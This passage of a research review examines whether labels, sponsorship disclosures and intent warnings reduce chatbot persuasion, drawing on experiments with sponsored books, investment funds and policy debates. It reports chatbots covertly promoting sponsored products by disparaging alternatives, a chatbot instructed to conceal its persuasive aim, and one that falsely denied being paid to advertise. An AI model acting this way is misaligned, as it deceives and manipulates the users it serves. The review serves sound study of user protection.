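Resistance in these experiments seems to come largely from counterarguing, which is easier against a fixed message because it can't reply. Suppose a warned reader thinks of three objections to an essay on car bans, and the essay addresses only one. The other two go unanswered, and the reader keeps their opinion. If the same reader types all three into a chatbot, it can answer each within seconds and add new evidence. The objections that protected the reader from the essay now give the chatbot more chances to persuade them. The consultants who challenged GPT-4 got this kind of response, with a stronger defence each time they pushed.

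Unlike an essay, a conversation also lets people ask for the best case against the chatbot's position, demand a source, or keep their objections to themselves. The older experiments cannot show which of these tendencies prevails, because their participants could not talk back to the persuader.

The volume of argument is another difference. Wood and Quinn found that neither the number nor the strength of a message's arguments reliably changed how well a warning worked. If that held for AI, making more arguments would not reliably weaken a warning. But the AI in the contest with human experts made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a warned person has to think of objections while reading them. So many claims might interfere with counterarguing, much as the unrelated tasks did in the distraction experiments. This is a guess by analogy, but the distraction results make it reasonable.

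Both bodies of research also concern people who already hold the view under attack. Inoculation research began with beliefs that nearly everyone shares, and Wood and Quinn included only messages that contradicted the audience's opinion. Many people who ask a chatbot about a policy, a purchase or a medical choice have no settled view, so they have no position to defend when warned, and a trainer does not know which belief to strengthen. Sagarin and colleagues' lesson suits these users better because it taught a way to judge sources rather than a defense of a particular conclusion.

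For these reasons, the pooled effect sizes are a poor basis for predicting how many points a warning would take off a chatbot's influence. If policy ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a protective effect of 0.38 is 9.5 points, which would cancel most of the roughly 13 points that the AI gained over a neutral chat. If a warning instead removes the same share of the effect as in Fukada's experiment, the reduction would be about 5 points. Both estimates draw on the same body of research and assume a user who cares about the topic at least as much as the average participant did. For topics that people did not care about, the measured protection was close to zero.

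## Experiments on disclosing sponsorship and conflicts of interest

A sponsorship disclosure helps people less than a good forewarning, because the word "Sponsored" beside a post comes with no advice to think of objections and little time to do so. Regulators in the United States and Europe require such labels. Researchers have for years tested them on television, blogs and social media, and more recently on chatbots.

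### Labels on paid posts

Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017), in *This Post Is Sponsored*, showed people a Facebook advertisement posted by either a brand or a celebrity, with or without the word "Sponsored". The label made people draw on their persuasion knowledge only when the post came from the celebrity. People presumably already knew that a brand's post was advertising, whereas a celebrity might like the product. This fits the prediction that a warning helps most when people learn something new from it. A chatbot probably resembles the celebrity more than the brand, since many users expect impartial advice from it.

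The effects of these labels vary by outcome, and the first outcome is whether people notice them. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* (2016) and concluded that awareness of disclosures is rather low. They recommend showing a disclosure for at least three seconds and explaining any logo in words. When many people overlook a label, its average effect understates its effect on those who read it. The average is still the relevant figure for a regulator because it includes the people who don't read the label and so aren't protected by it.

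People who notice a label usually understand it. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, pooled 57 data sets from 61 papers and found that disclosure increased recognition of advertising, persuasion knowledge and resistance. "Resistance" here means only scepticism, critical reading and feeling deceived.

Disclosure also lowered people's opinion of the brand, of the source and of the content's credibility. The 2016 review had found the evidence on brand attitudes inconclusive. Pooling more data can reveal a small effect that single studies miss. Eisend and colleagues also found that the results varied with the wording and timing of the disclosure, the product and the audience. These comparisons are between labelled and unlabelled advertising, so they show that labels reduce an advertisement's effect but not how much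 of the effect remains.

The evidence on behaviour is the weakest. In the Facebook experiment, people who recognised the post as advertising trusted it less, and those who trusted it less were less inclined to like, share or comment on it. But the experiment measured intentions, not behaviour, and declining to share a post is very different from declining to buy. The 2016 review also found mixed results for purchase intentions.

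Recognising an advertisement and understanding its purpose also seem to have different effects. In the meta-analysis, people who recognised content as sponsored remembered the brand better but did not think less of it. Only those who understood that the content was meant to persuade them tended to change their opinion. These findings are correlations, since people were not randomly assigned to recognise or understand the advertising. If the relationships are causal, a label that people notice without thinking about its meaning could help the advertiser by making the brand more memorable.

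### Human advisers who declare an interest

A label leaves the advertisement itself unchanged. A human adviser who has to declare a conflict of interest can change the advice, and Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that this can defeat the purpose. In their experiment, people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate and others if it was high. The averages, rounded to the nearest dollar, were:

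| Adviser's pay depended on | Advice | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

People discounted the advice more after the disclosure, by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, so the guesses ended up slightly higher than without disclosure. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate once the other person had been warned, or may have expected a discount and added enough to cancel it.

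Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people trusted advice less after the adviser declared an interest, yet felt more pressure to follow it. After the disclosure, rejecting the advice looked like accusing the adviser of dishonesty and cost the adviser money. People felt less pressure when someone else made the disclosure, when they could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

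These conditions often hold for someone using a chatbot, who usually decides alone and doesn't have to worry about hurting an adviser's feelings. The social pressure should therefore be weaker, although nobody in these experiments took advice from a machine. Exaggeration is harder to rule out, because an operator could make its language model sell harder once a label starts to reduce sales, even if the model doesn't feel entitled to anything.

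### Sponsored books with a label

The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the most direct test of a sponsorship label on a persuasive chatbot. Shoppers described what they liked to read, and the chatbot showed five matching books at a time, one of them sponsored. If shoppers chose at random, a fifth would pick a sponsored book. The researchers used five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

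| What shoppers used | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books strongly | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
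| The same, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |

Chatting in itself made little difference, since the figure for the chatbot with neutral descriptions was not reliably higher than the search page's. Active promotion raised the chatbot's figure by 34.4 points. The label and the warning reduced that increase by 5.7 points, or about 17%.

That reduction was not statistically significant, but the result does not rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 12.6-point drop, which would be more than a third of the chatbot's persuasive effect, to a 1.1-point rise. Adjusting for the study's ten comparisons widens the interval to between a 15.2-point drop and a 3.8-point rise.

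The experiment was designed with about 400 people per group to detect differences of around 10 points. If the label's true effect were the 5.7 points observed, an experiment of this size would, by a rough calculation, fail to reach significance more than 60% of the time, even without the correction for multiple comparisons. An 80% chance of detecting that effect would have required about 1,200 people per group. The results do make it unlikely that the label removed half of the chatbot's influence.

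The comparison has another weakness, which the confidence interval does not reflect. Salvi and colleagues did not randomly assign shoppers to the labelled or unlabelled chatbot. Shoppers used the unlabelled chatbot in one study, between 19 and 26 January 2026, and the labelled one in another, between 9 and 11 February. The researchers recruited both groups in the same way, so they are probably similar. But if the February shoppers were more willing to follow recommendations, the label would look less effective than it was.

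The subtle chatbot does allow a properly randomised comparison with the labelled one, because both ran in February. Shoppers chose sponsored books 14.8 points more often with the labelled chatbot, which promoted them strongly, than with the subtle one, which was unlabelled and promoted them gently. Any protective effect of the label would have reduced this difference, so the strength of the promotion affected shoppers' choices more than the label did.

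Much of the chatbots' persuasion was in their descriptions of the unsponsored books, which carried no label. The chatbots often praised the sponsored book while attaching warnings to the others or giving them only a flat line or two. When promoting strongly, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Shoppers were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot had criticized or neglected the alternatives. This is a correlation, as the researchers did not control which techniques the models used. But it points to a limit of product labels, since labeling one book "Sponsored" does not disclose that the chatbot is underselling the other four.

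The labelled chatbots also offer a partial test of whether disclosure encourages exaggeration, as it did among the advisers with the coin jars. These chatbots were told in their instructions that sponsored books would carry a mark, yet they used almost the same techniques as the unlabelled ones, and differences in technique explained practically none of the gap between the two groups. Occasionally, though, a labelled chatbot used one new tactic, presenting the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality.

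### What the shoppers noticed and kept

To calculate the detection score, Salvi and colleagues first asked shoppers whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Shoppers who said no scored zero. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the chatbot had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored.

In the labelled group, the 39.9% who reported bias were right about 87.3% of the books they picked, so the low overall score of 35.1% comes mainly from the people who reported none. Some of them may have missed the labels, and others may have seen them but not thought of openly disclosed sponsorship as bias. The survey did not ask whether they had seen the labels, so the score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

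After choosing, shoppers could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books had been sponsored, and offered the same choice again:

| What shoppers used | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept it after |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot, strong promotion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chatbot, strong promotion, labelled | 38.8% | 33.8% |

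The debriefing put the labelled group off their books as much as the unlabelled group, even though the labelled group had known about the sponsorship all along. Salvi and colleagues conclude that explaining how the chatbot had steered people informed them more than the labels did. That seems plausible, although learning that they had been in a study of manipulation might put anyone off their purchase. Most people who had kept their book still kept it after the debriefing. In the labelled group, 23 of about 155 switched to the dollar.

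This is weaker evidence of satisfaction than it may appear. Shoppers could trade the book for a dollar but not for another book, so someone who regretted being steered might still have kept it.

Ignoring the label may also have been sensible, because the sponsored book was picked at random from the five matching books and so was on average as suitable as the rest. To show that disclosure fails to prevent harm, an experiment would need a sponsored product that is clearly worse than the alternatives.

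### A worse fund and a bank with a stake

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) report an online experiment in which investors decided how much of 100 currency units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. The investors then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

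The better fund depends only on the amount invested. For someone putting in 100 units each time, the first fund's fees leave (100 − 2) × 0.91, or 89.2 units of each payment before any growth, and the second fund's leave (100 − 6) × 0.97, or 91.2. For someone putting in 50, the figures are 43.7 and 42.7, so the first fund is better. The index multiplies both by the same amount, so an investor who picks the wrong fund ends up with less than the other fund would have paid, whether the index rises or falls. No difference in taste or appetite for risk can justify that choice.

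The researchers randomly picked which of the two funds a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini would recommend. In one version, the chatbot appeared as a neutral AI adviser. In another, it belonged to the investor's bank, and investors learned that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. The researchers did not disclose the size of the bonus or which fund would trigger it. Other investors took advice from people who stood to earn a commission, which the researchers disclosed in the same way. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

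| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained person, commission disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser, commission disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Greubel and colleagues expected the bank's disclosed interest to make investors more sceptical, but found no sign that it did. The gap between the two columns, which measures how far an adviser could move people, was 52.8 points for the neutral chatbot and 54.8 for the bank's. A rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that the disclosure could have narrowed this gap by at most about 7 points, or a seventh of the chatbot's influence. This limit is tighter than the one from the bookshop, mainly because this experiment measured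 persuasion in both directions.

The researchers ran the versions one after another in April and May 2026, so they did not randomly assign investors to the neutral and bank versions either, although adjusting for differences between participants barely changed the estimates. The bank group also saw the bank's name and the disclosure together. Some investors may have trusted a bank's chatbot more than an anonymous one, which could have hidden any suspicion the disclosure aroused.

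The disclosure was also vague. To use it, investors had to infer that a bank with a stake would probably recommend whichever fund paid it, and that its recommendation was therefore no evidence of quality. They could then have done the calculation themselves, since both fees were on the screen. A notice naming the fund that paid the bank would have made the first inference unnecessary, but this experiment did not test one.

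The bank's chatbot swayed even investors who usually chose well alone. Among those who invested 67 units or more, for whom the fund with the lower percentage fee was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 47.9% did when the chatbot promoted the other fund. Greubel and colleagues point out that many of these investors may just have been looking for the lowest management fee out of habit. That would explain how a confident argument about the other fee could change their choice.

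People also remained open to persuasion by human advisers who had a disclosed commission. The experiment had no group with an undisclosed commission, so it cannot show whether disclosure made the advisers exaggerate or pressure their clients.

### Advertisements inside answers

In both of these experiments, users knew they were choosing a product, but an advertisement can also appear in an answer about something else. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this. Its 179 participants used a chatbot, running on either GPT-4o or the even older GPT-3.5, for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. In some groups, the chatbot worked products into its replies, choosing them to suit the topic and what it had inferred about the user. For example, it praised the design software Canva in a cover letter for a teaching job.

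In the labelled groups, a small blue "Sponsored" link appeared at the bottom right of every answer that contained an advertisement. About half of these participants did not notice it, even though the median participant sent the chatbot 20 messages, and no more than four clicked on it for an explanation. Its position may be part of the reason, since GPT-4o's answers were typically several hundred words long. Tang and colleagues modelled the link on search engines' disclosures, so the result is a reason for caution about using the same design in chatbots.

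People who received unlabelled advertisements from GPT-4o rated it as more credible and helpful than people who used it without advertisements. Some mistook the links to sponsored products for references. People who saw labelled advertisements gave lower ratings on every measure than those who saw unlabelled ones. These groups had only about 30 people each, and the researchers measured opinions of the chatbot but not purchases. The study therefore shows more about whether people notice a label than about whether it protects them.

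Roughly 18 participants responded to the advertising by asking the chatbot about the products or telling it to leave them out, far more than clicked on the link. GPT-4o tended to comply, while GPT-3.5 struggled to. When one participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, the chatbot replied that it was not. An explanation that people can ask for in the conversation might reach more of them than a link beneath it, but only if the chatbot answers truthfully.

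### How chatbots label advertising now

Commercial practice differs from these experiments. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. It places them below the answer, labels them "Sponsored" and states that they do not influence the answer. Google also uses the label "Sponsored" for advertisements in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results.

If companies keep to that separation, the most relevant result from the bookshop experiment is for the chatbot that put sponsored books first and described every book neutrally. With that chatbot, 26.8% of shoppers chose a sponsored book, only a little above chance. The figures of 61.2% and 55.5% are for a chatbot whose own recommendations are for sale, and they indicate what could happen if a company dropped the separation and relied on a label instead.

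A "Sponsored" label on a box below the answer does not show that the answer itself is independent. The EU's AI Act does not solve this problem because, as Greubel and colleagues point out, its general transparency rule does not require providers to reveal whose interests the AI serves.

In the United States, financial law requires more than disclosure. Under Regulation Best Interest, brokers who recommend securities to ordinary customers must also consider costs and reasonable alternatives. Greubel and colleagues propose a similar check for AI advice. Under it, a firm's chatbot could not recommend a product when an equivalent one leaves the customer better off in every case, unless the firm can document a reason specific to that customer. This check would have caught the worse fund in their experiment, but it would not have caught the sponsored books, because none of them was demonstrably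 worse than the others. For such cases, Salvi and colleagues suggest separating the system that recommends products from the company's commercial goals and having outsiders audit the chatbot's instructions and behaviour.

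## Experiments on AI labels and warnings of persuasive intent

In most experiments with written or spoken argument, labels that identify the source as an AI leave persuasion almost unchanged. EU lawmakers chose this kind of label for chatbots, but unlike a "Sponsored" label, it does not tell people that somebody has an interest in what they are reading. Telling people that the AI is trying to persuade them, or might be, reduces persuasion more, and in one experiment it halved the change in attitudes.

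### Labels that name the author

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans each read one AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They chose little-discussed policies, on which people would be open to persuasion, and corrected the factual errors in the messages. Some participants read that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, some that a human policy expert had written it, and some read nothing about the author. According to the preprint, GPT-4o wrote the messages in June 2024, so the results reflect attitudes to AI from that year.

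The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed support by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so it removed at most about a fifth of the messages' effect and probably much less. With or without the label, readers judged the message equally accurate and were equally willing to share it.

The label changed people's beliefs about who wrote the message. Without the label, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. With the label, 94.6% thought an AI had. The labeled message still persuaded people, although the word "expert" in the label may have offset some distrust that a plainer label would have caused.

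*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for conversations. Its 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. Some participants expected to talk to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no reliable difference between the AI and "expert" groups. In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner in terms that clearly meant a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

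*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same method and found a large difference. The researchers recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine who believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against it. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 12.9 points among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to feel less judged by a machine, but participants rated the supposed human as more neutral.

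Part of that gap may come from how Ballot and colleagues selected participants. They removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 182 in that group, but had no reason to remove similar people from the AI group. Sceptical people may be harder to persuade in general. If the 87 were included and had moved only as much as the AI group, the gap would shrink from 5.9 points to about 4. If they had not moved at all, it would shrink to less than 2. So the size of the effect is doubtful, though some effect seems likely. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the field, describes a similar result from Ji and Zhang, in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive.

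Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health topics, and warier of it in general than they were when Boissin and colleagues ran their experiment. Both experiments compared an honest label with a false human identity. They therefore show how much persuasiveness a chatbot might gain by posing as a person, not how much it would lose from a label when most users already recognise it as AI.

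*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labeling an AI-generated image reduced people's belief in what it implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. That makes sense, because a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, whereas an argument for a policy can be equally good whoever wrote it.

### An identity label against an intent disclosure

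Rauchfleisch and Jungherr directly compared AI labels with warnings of persuasive intent in the last week of July 2026. Each of their 1,500 UK participants discussed one of 60 policy proposals with GPT-5.6 Terra, which the survey introduced as outreach from a campaign. The proposals came from the levers experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked four from each of 15 policy areas and favoured those on which AI had been most persuasive, so their figures do not describe an average political issue.

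A third of the participants saw an ordinary chat window. Another third first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and an explanation that their partner was a chatbot, not a person. Banners above and below the messages repeated this throughout the chat.

The remaining third saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. The disclosure warned that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for, and said it would use facts, data and expert opinions. It also revealed that the chatbot had been told not to admit its aim, and quoted the chatbot's instructions. The banner repeated that the chatbot had been told to change people's opinions. The server that ran the chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to it.

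| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points | Correctly recalled the notice | Openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | – | 7.1% |
| Identity label | 13.1 | 97.8% | 7.5% |
| Identity label and intent disclosure | 6.3 | 79.1% | 15.5% |

After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2 points, or about 35% to 73% of the 12.6-point shift). The reduction was similar for the more and the less persuadable halves of the issues. The model also estimated a reduction for each of the 60 issues, but this is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it seems, because the model pulls each issue's estimate towards the overall average.

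About a fifth of the people who saw the disclosure did not recall it afterwards. If the disclosure had no effect on these people, it reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among those who recalled it.

### What the equivalence test adds

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, since a small or noisy experiment can easily miss one. An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. Before collecting data, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set the largest effect they would treat as practically nothing at 3.7 points in either direction, or a Cohen's d of 0.15. They then tested whether the data ruled out a reduction of 3.7 points or more, and whether the data ruled out an increase that large. Researchers can call two groups equivalent only if both tests succeed.

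Running each test at a 5% error rate is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits. The label's estimated effect was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, which is well within the limits. The result would have passed even with limits of ±2.1 points.

The 3.7-point limit is generous. A label that removed 3.6 points would have cut the chatbot's influence by more than a quarter, which many regulators would call a success. The narrow interval rules out an effect close to that size, but an effect of a point or two remains possible.

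The raw figures differ by half a point (13.1 against 12.6), which is more than the estimate of 0.06. The people who saw the label happened to start 1.7 points lower. In this experiment, each point lower at the start went with a rise about 0.3 points larger, so the lower start accounts for the half point.

### Why the label failed and the disclosure worked

The label added almost no new information. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants whom they had talked to, 98% of those without a label said it was an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of them falsely remembered seeing a label.

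But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues told many people something new and still made no difference. Most people seem to see no particular reason to discount an argument just because an AI produced it, but learning that the AI was instructed to persuade them does give them a reason, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts.

People who saw the intent disclosure reported more counterarguing and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were hardly any angrier than people without a notice. They also wrote slightly more messages (3.4 against 3.0), so they did not resist by cutting the chat short. These results fit Petty and Cacioppo's account, in which warned people look for objections, better than they fit an angry form of reactance. But participants reported these reactions after giving their final attitudes, so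 the reports cannot establish what caused the resistance.

The experiment also can't show which part of the disclosure worked, because a single card gave the aim, the direction, the method, the quoted instructions and the order to conceal the aim. The order to conceal may explain much of the effect, since people have good reason to distrust a speaker who is hiding something. If so, a legal duty to disclose would protect people less than the experiment suggests, because a campaign that had to reveal its chatbot's aim would have no reason to tell the chatbot to hide it, and its card wouldn't include that order.

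Measuring the effect of each part separately would require more groups, such as one that learns only the aim and another that learns both the aim and the instruction to conceal it. By a rough calculation, an experiment with groups of 500 can reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 points or more, so dividing a 6.8-point effect among five parts would require much larger groups.

### A general warning about AI

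Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a vaguer notice in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Their general warning told people that language models can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced. It also said that models sometimes make honest mistakes but can have other motives, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may stress one side of an issue. It did not say that the chatbot in the experiment would do any of this.

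In their first study, 1,992 Americans discussed denser housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was the average of four opinion questions and a choice between two organisations that might receive $100, one opposed to gentrification and one in favour of zoning reform. The warning reduced the shift in this outcome by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9).

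In the second study, 1,216 Americans each talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or background checks for gun buyers. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Another group read the same warning and was also told whether the AI was instructed to make them agree or disagree. This group shifted 3.5 points less than unwarned people.

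Naming the direction thus added only 0.3 points, which was not a detectable gain. Wood and Quinn's pooled results for human persuaders had also shown no advantage for more specific notices, although theory had suggested one. The direction is easy to work out anyway, because the chatbot starts arguing in its first messages. Still, a rough calculation from the reported test puts the uncertainty at about 3 points either way, so the study could have missed a gain as large as the general warning's whole effect.

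### Why 2.06 points is not 48.1% of 8.42

Orchinik and Rand combined both studies (3,208 people) and report that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). They also report a pooled reduction of 2.06 points and a shift of 8.42 points among unwarned people, but 2.06 is only 24% of 8.42.

The figures do not contradict each other, because each is a separate average. To get the 48.1%, the researchers made 32 comparisons, two from the housing study and 30 from the other (two warnings on each of 15 questions). In each they divided the warning's effect by the shift among unwarned people, and then they averaged the percentages. An invented example with two topics shows what this does:

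| Topic | Shift without warning | Removed by the warning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 4 points | 2.4 points | 60% |
| Gun checks | 16 points | 3.2 points | 20% |
| Average | 10 points | 2.8 points | 40% |

The average reduction across topics is 40%, but the average number of points removed is only 28% of the average shift. The figures differ because the 40% gives every topic equal weight, including those on which the chatbot had little effect.

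Weighting can widen the difference, because a meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise estimates, and an estimate that is precise in points may be imprecise as a percentage. For example, an uncertainty of 2 points is a tenth of a 20-point shift but half of a 4-point shift. The same comparison can therefore get much more weight in one average than in another. The 8.42-point estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3 points.

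Orchinik and Rand do not treat the 8.42 points as a clean estimate of the AI's effect. The AI argued against each person's first answer, unless that answer was between 40 and 60, in which case it argued a randomly chosen side. It therefore usually pushed people towards the middle. Extreme first answers tend to drift that way anyway, and the studies had no neutral conversation to measure that drift.

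The drift cancels out in the comparison between warned and unwarned people, but it distorts the percentage reduction. If 2 of the 8.42 points were drift, for example, the 2.06-point reduction would be 32% of the remainder instead of 24% of the total. The true percentage reduction is therefore probably somewhat larger than reported.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice also removed about half of the AI's persuasive effect, but the reduction was larger in absolute terms, at 6.8 points compared with 1.8 to 3.5 for the American warnings. Their British participants read the chatbot's actual instructions and saw a reminder on the screen throughout the chat, which may explain part of the difference. The studies also used different models, issues and ways of choosing the side the AI would argue.

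### Warnings and factual beliefs

These experiments concern opinions about policy, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on beliefs about facts. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its 2,144 American participants each held a view that mainstream economists reject, for example that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 was told to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful.

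Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. For others, a stronger version added political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a photograph of him beside a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception then changed as follows, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Notice | Fall in agreement | Reduction in the AI's effect |
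|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Partisan bias, milder version | 0.93 | 23% |
| Partisan bias, stronger version | 0.86 | 28% |

Among people who had agreed strongly with the misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning. A warning that AI systems can be biased, without naming a side, weakened persuasion less than either partisan version. Naming a side may have mattered here because the warning presented the AI as a political opponent, whereas Orchinik and Rand only told people which answer the AI would argue for.

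The warning was about bias, not intent to persuade, so how well an intent disclosure works on factual beliefs remains untested. The experiment does show that a notice can weaken AI's influence on questions with a fairly settled answer. The downside was that the AI was putting forward the expert view, so participants who saw the warning were more likely to keep their misconception.

The same concern applies to the British experiment. An automated fact-check by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims as accurate, so the disclosure mostly reduced the influence of true statements. Discounting facts that an advocate has selected can be reasonable, but none of these experiments had the AI make both sound and misleading arguments to test whether people could tell them apart.

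### Warnings about microtargeting

Microtargeting means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings against microtargeting in three studies with a total of 1,767 people. The studies used real political ads from Facebook, not a chatbot. A language model estimated how much each ad's text would appeal to people high or low in the personality trait of openness to experience.

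Each participant rated the persuasiveness of 15 advertisements on a five-point scale. Ten matched the participant's personality, and a pop-up covered five of these until the participant closed it. The final version of the pop-up said that the advertisement seemed to be written in a style tailored to appeal to the reader, probably because of microtargeting.

| Study | Advantage of targeted advertisements | Reduction from the pop-up |
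|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 0.171 | 0.063 |

Carrella and colleagues conclude from equivalence tests that the pop-up had practically no effect. But the tests treated effects within 0.126 points of zero as negligible, and the advantage of targeting was only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a warning that removed more than half of that advantage could have counted as having no effect. In a simple average of the three studies, the pop-up reduced the advantage by about 23%, though the reduction was statistically significant only in the last study. The pop-up clearly did not cancel the targeting, but the evidence that it did nothing is weaker than the tests suggest.

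The wording may also have weakened the warning. Carrella and colleagues note that people may have taken it as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. The researchers also measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, not whether the advertisements changed their minds. In AI advocacy, a warning about tailoring would have little persuasive effect to counter anyway, because tailoring barely made political chatbots more persuasive in the levers experiments.

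### Did warned people say what the researchers wanted to hear?

Warned participants may have reported little change to please the researchers or to avoid looking gullible. General evidence suggests that the wish to please is a modest problem. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites research by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the results. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites work from 2018 that found only modest effects of this kind in typical online experiments. In the pop-up studies, the same people rated advertisements with and without a warning, so they could easily have guessed the purpose and given the warned advertisements lower ratings, but they barely did.

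The wish not to look gullible is harder to rule out. People can have it without caring what the researchers expect, and reading on a card that a chatbot will try to change their opinion seems likely to trigger it.

The conversations provide some evidence that the warnings changed how people engaged with the AI, as well as their final answers. In the British experiment, people who had seen the intent disclosure were about twice as likely to disagree openly with the chatbot before they gave their second rating. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read their strongest warning wrote more and argued more. Some participants may have argued for appearance's sake, however.

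Protection measured by a choice with consequences would be harder to attribute to the rival explanation. Orchinik and Rand included one such choice, the $100 donation, but they averaged it with four other items and do not report its result separately. None of the experiments gave people a warning followed by a neutral conversation. The rival explanation probably accounts for some of the measured protection, though nobody yet knows how much. It is unlikely to account for all of the protection, given the extra disagreement in the chats.

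### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act relies on disclosing that a chatbot is an AI. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page requires providers to design chatbots so that users learn this by the start of the interaction, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Companies might argue that it usually is obvious, because 98% of the British participants who were given no label knew they were talking to an AI. But the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, calls for a narrow reading of the exception. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

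Under a separate rule for written messages, anyone who uses AI professionally to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign therefore doesn't have to label AI-written leaflets that its staff have properly checked. Based on the evidence from Gallegos and colleagues, this exemption probably reduces readers' protection against persuasion only a little.

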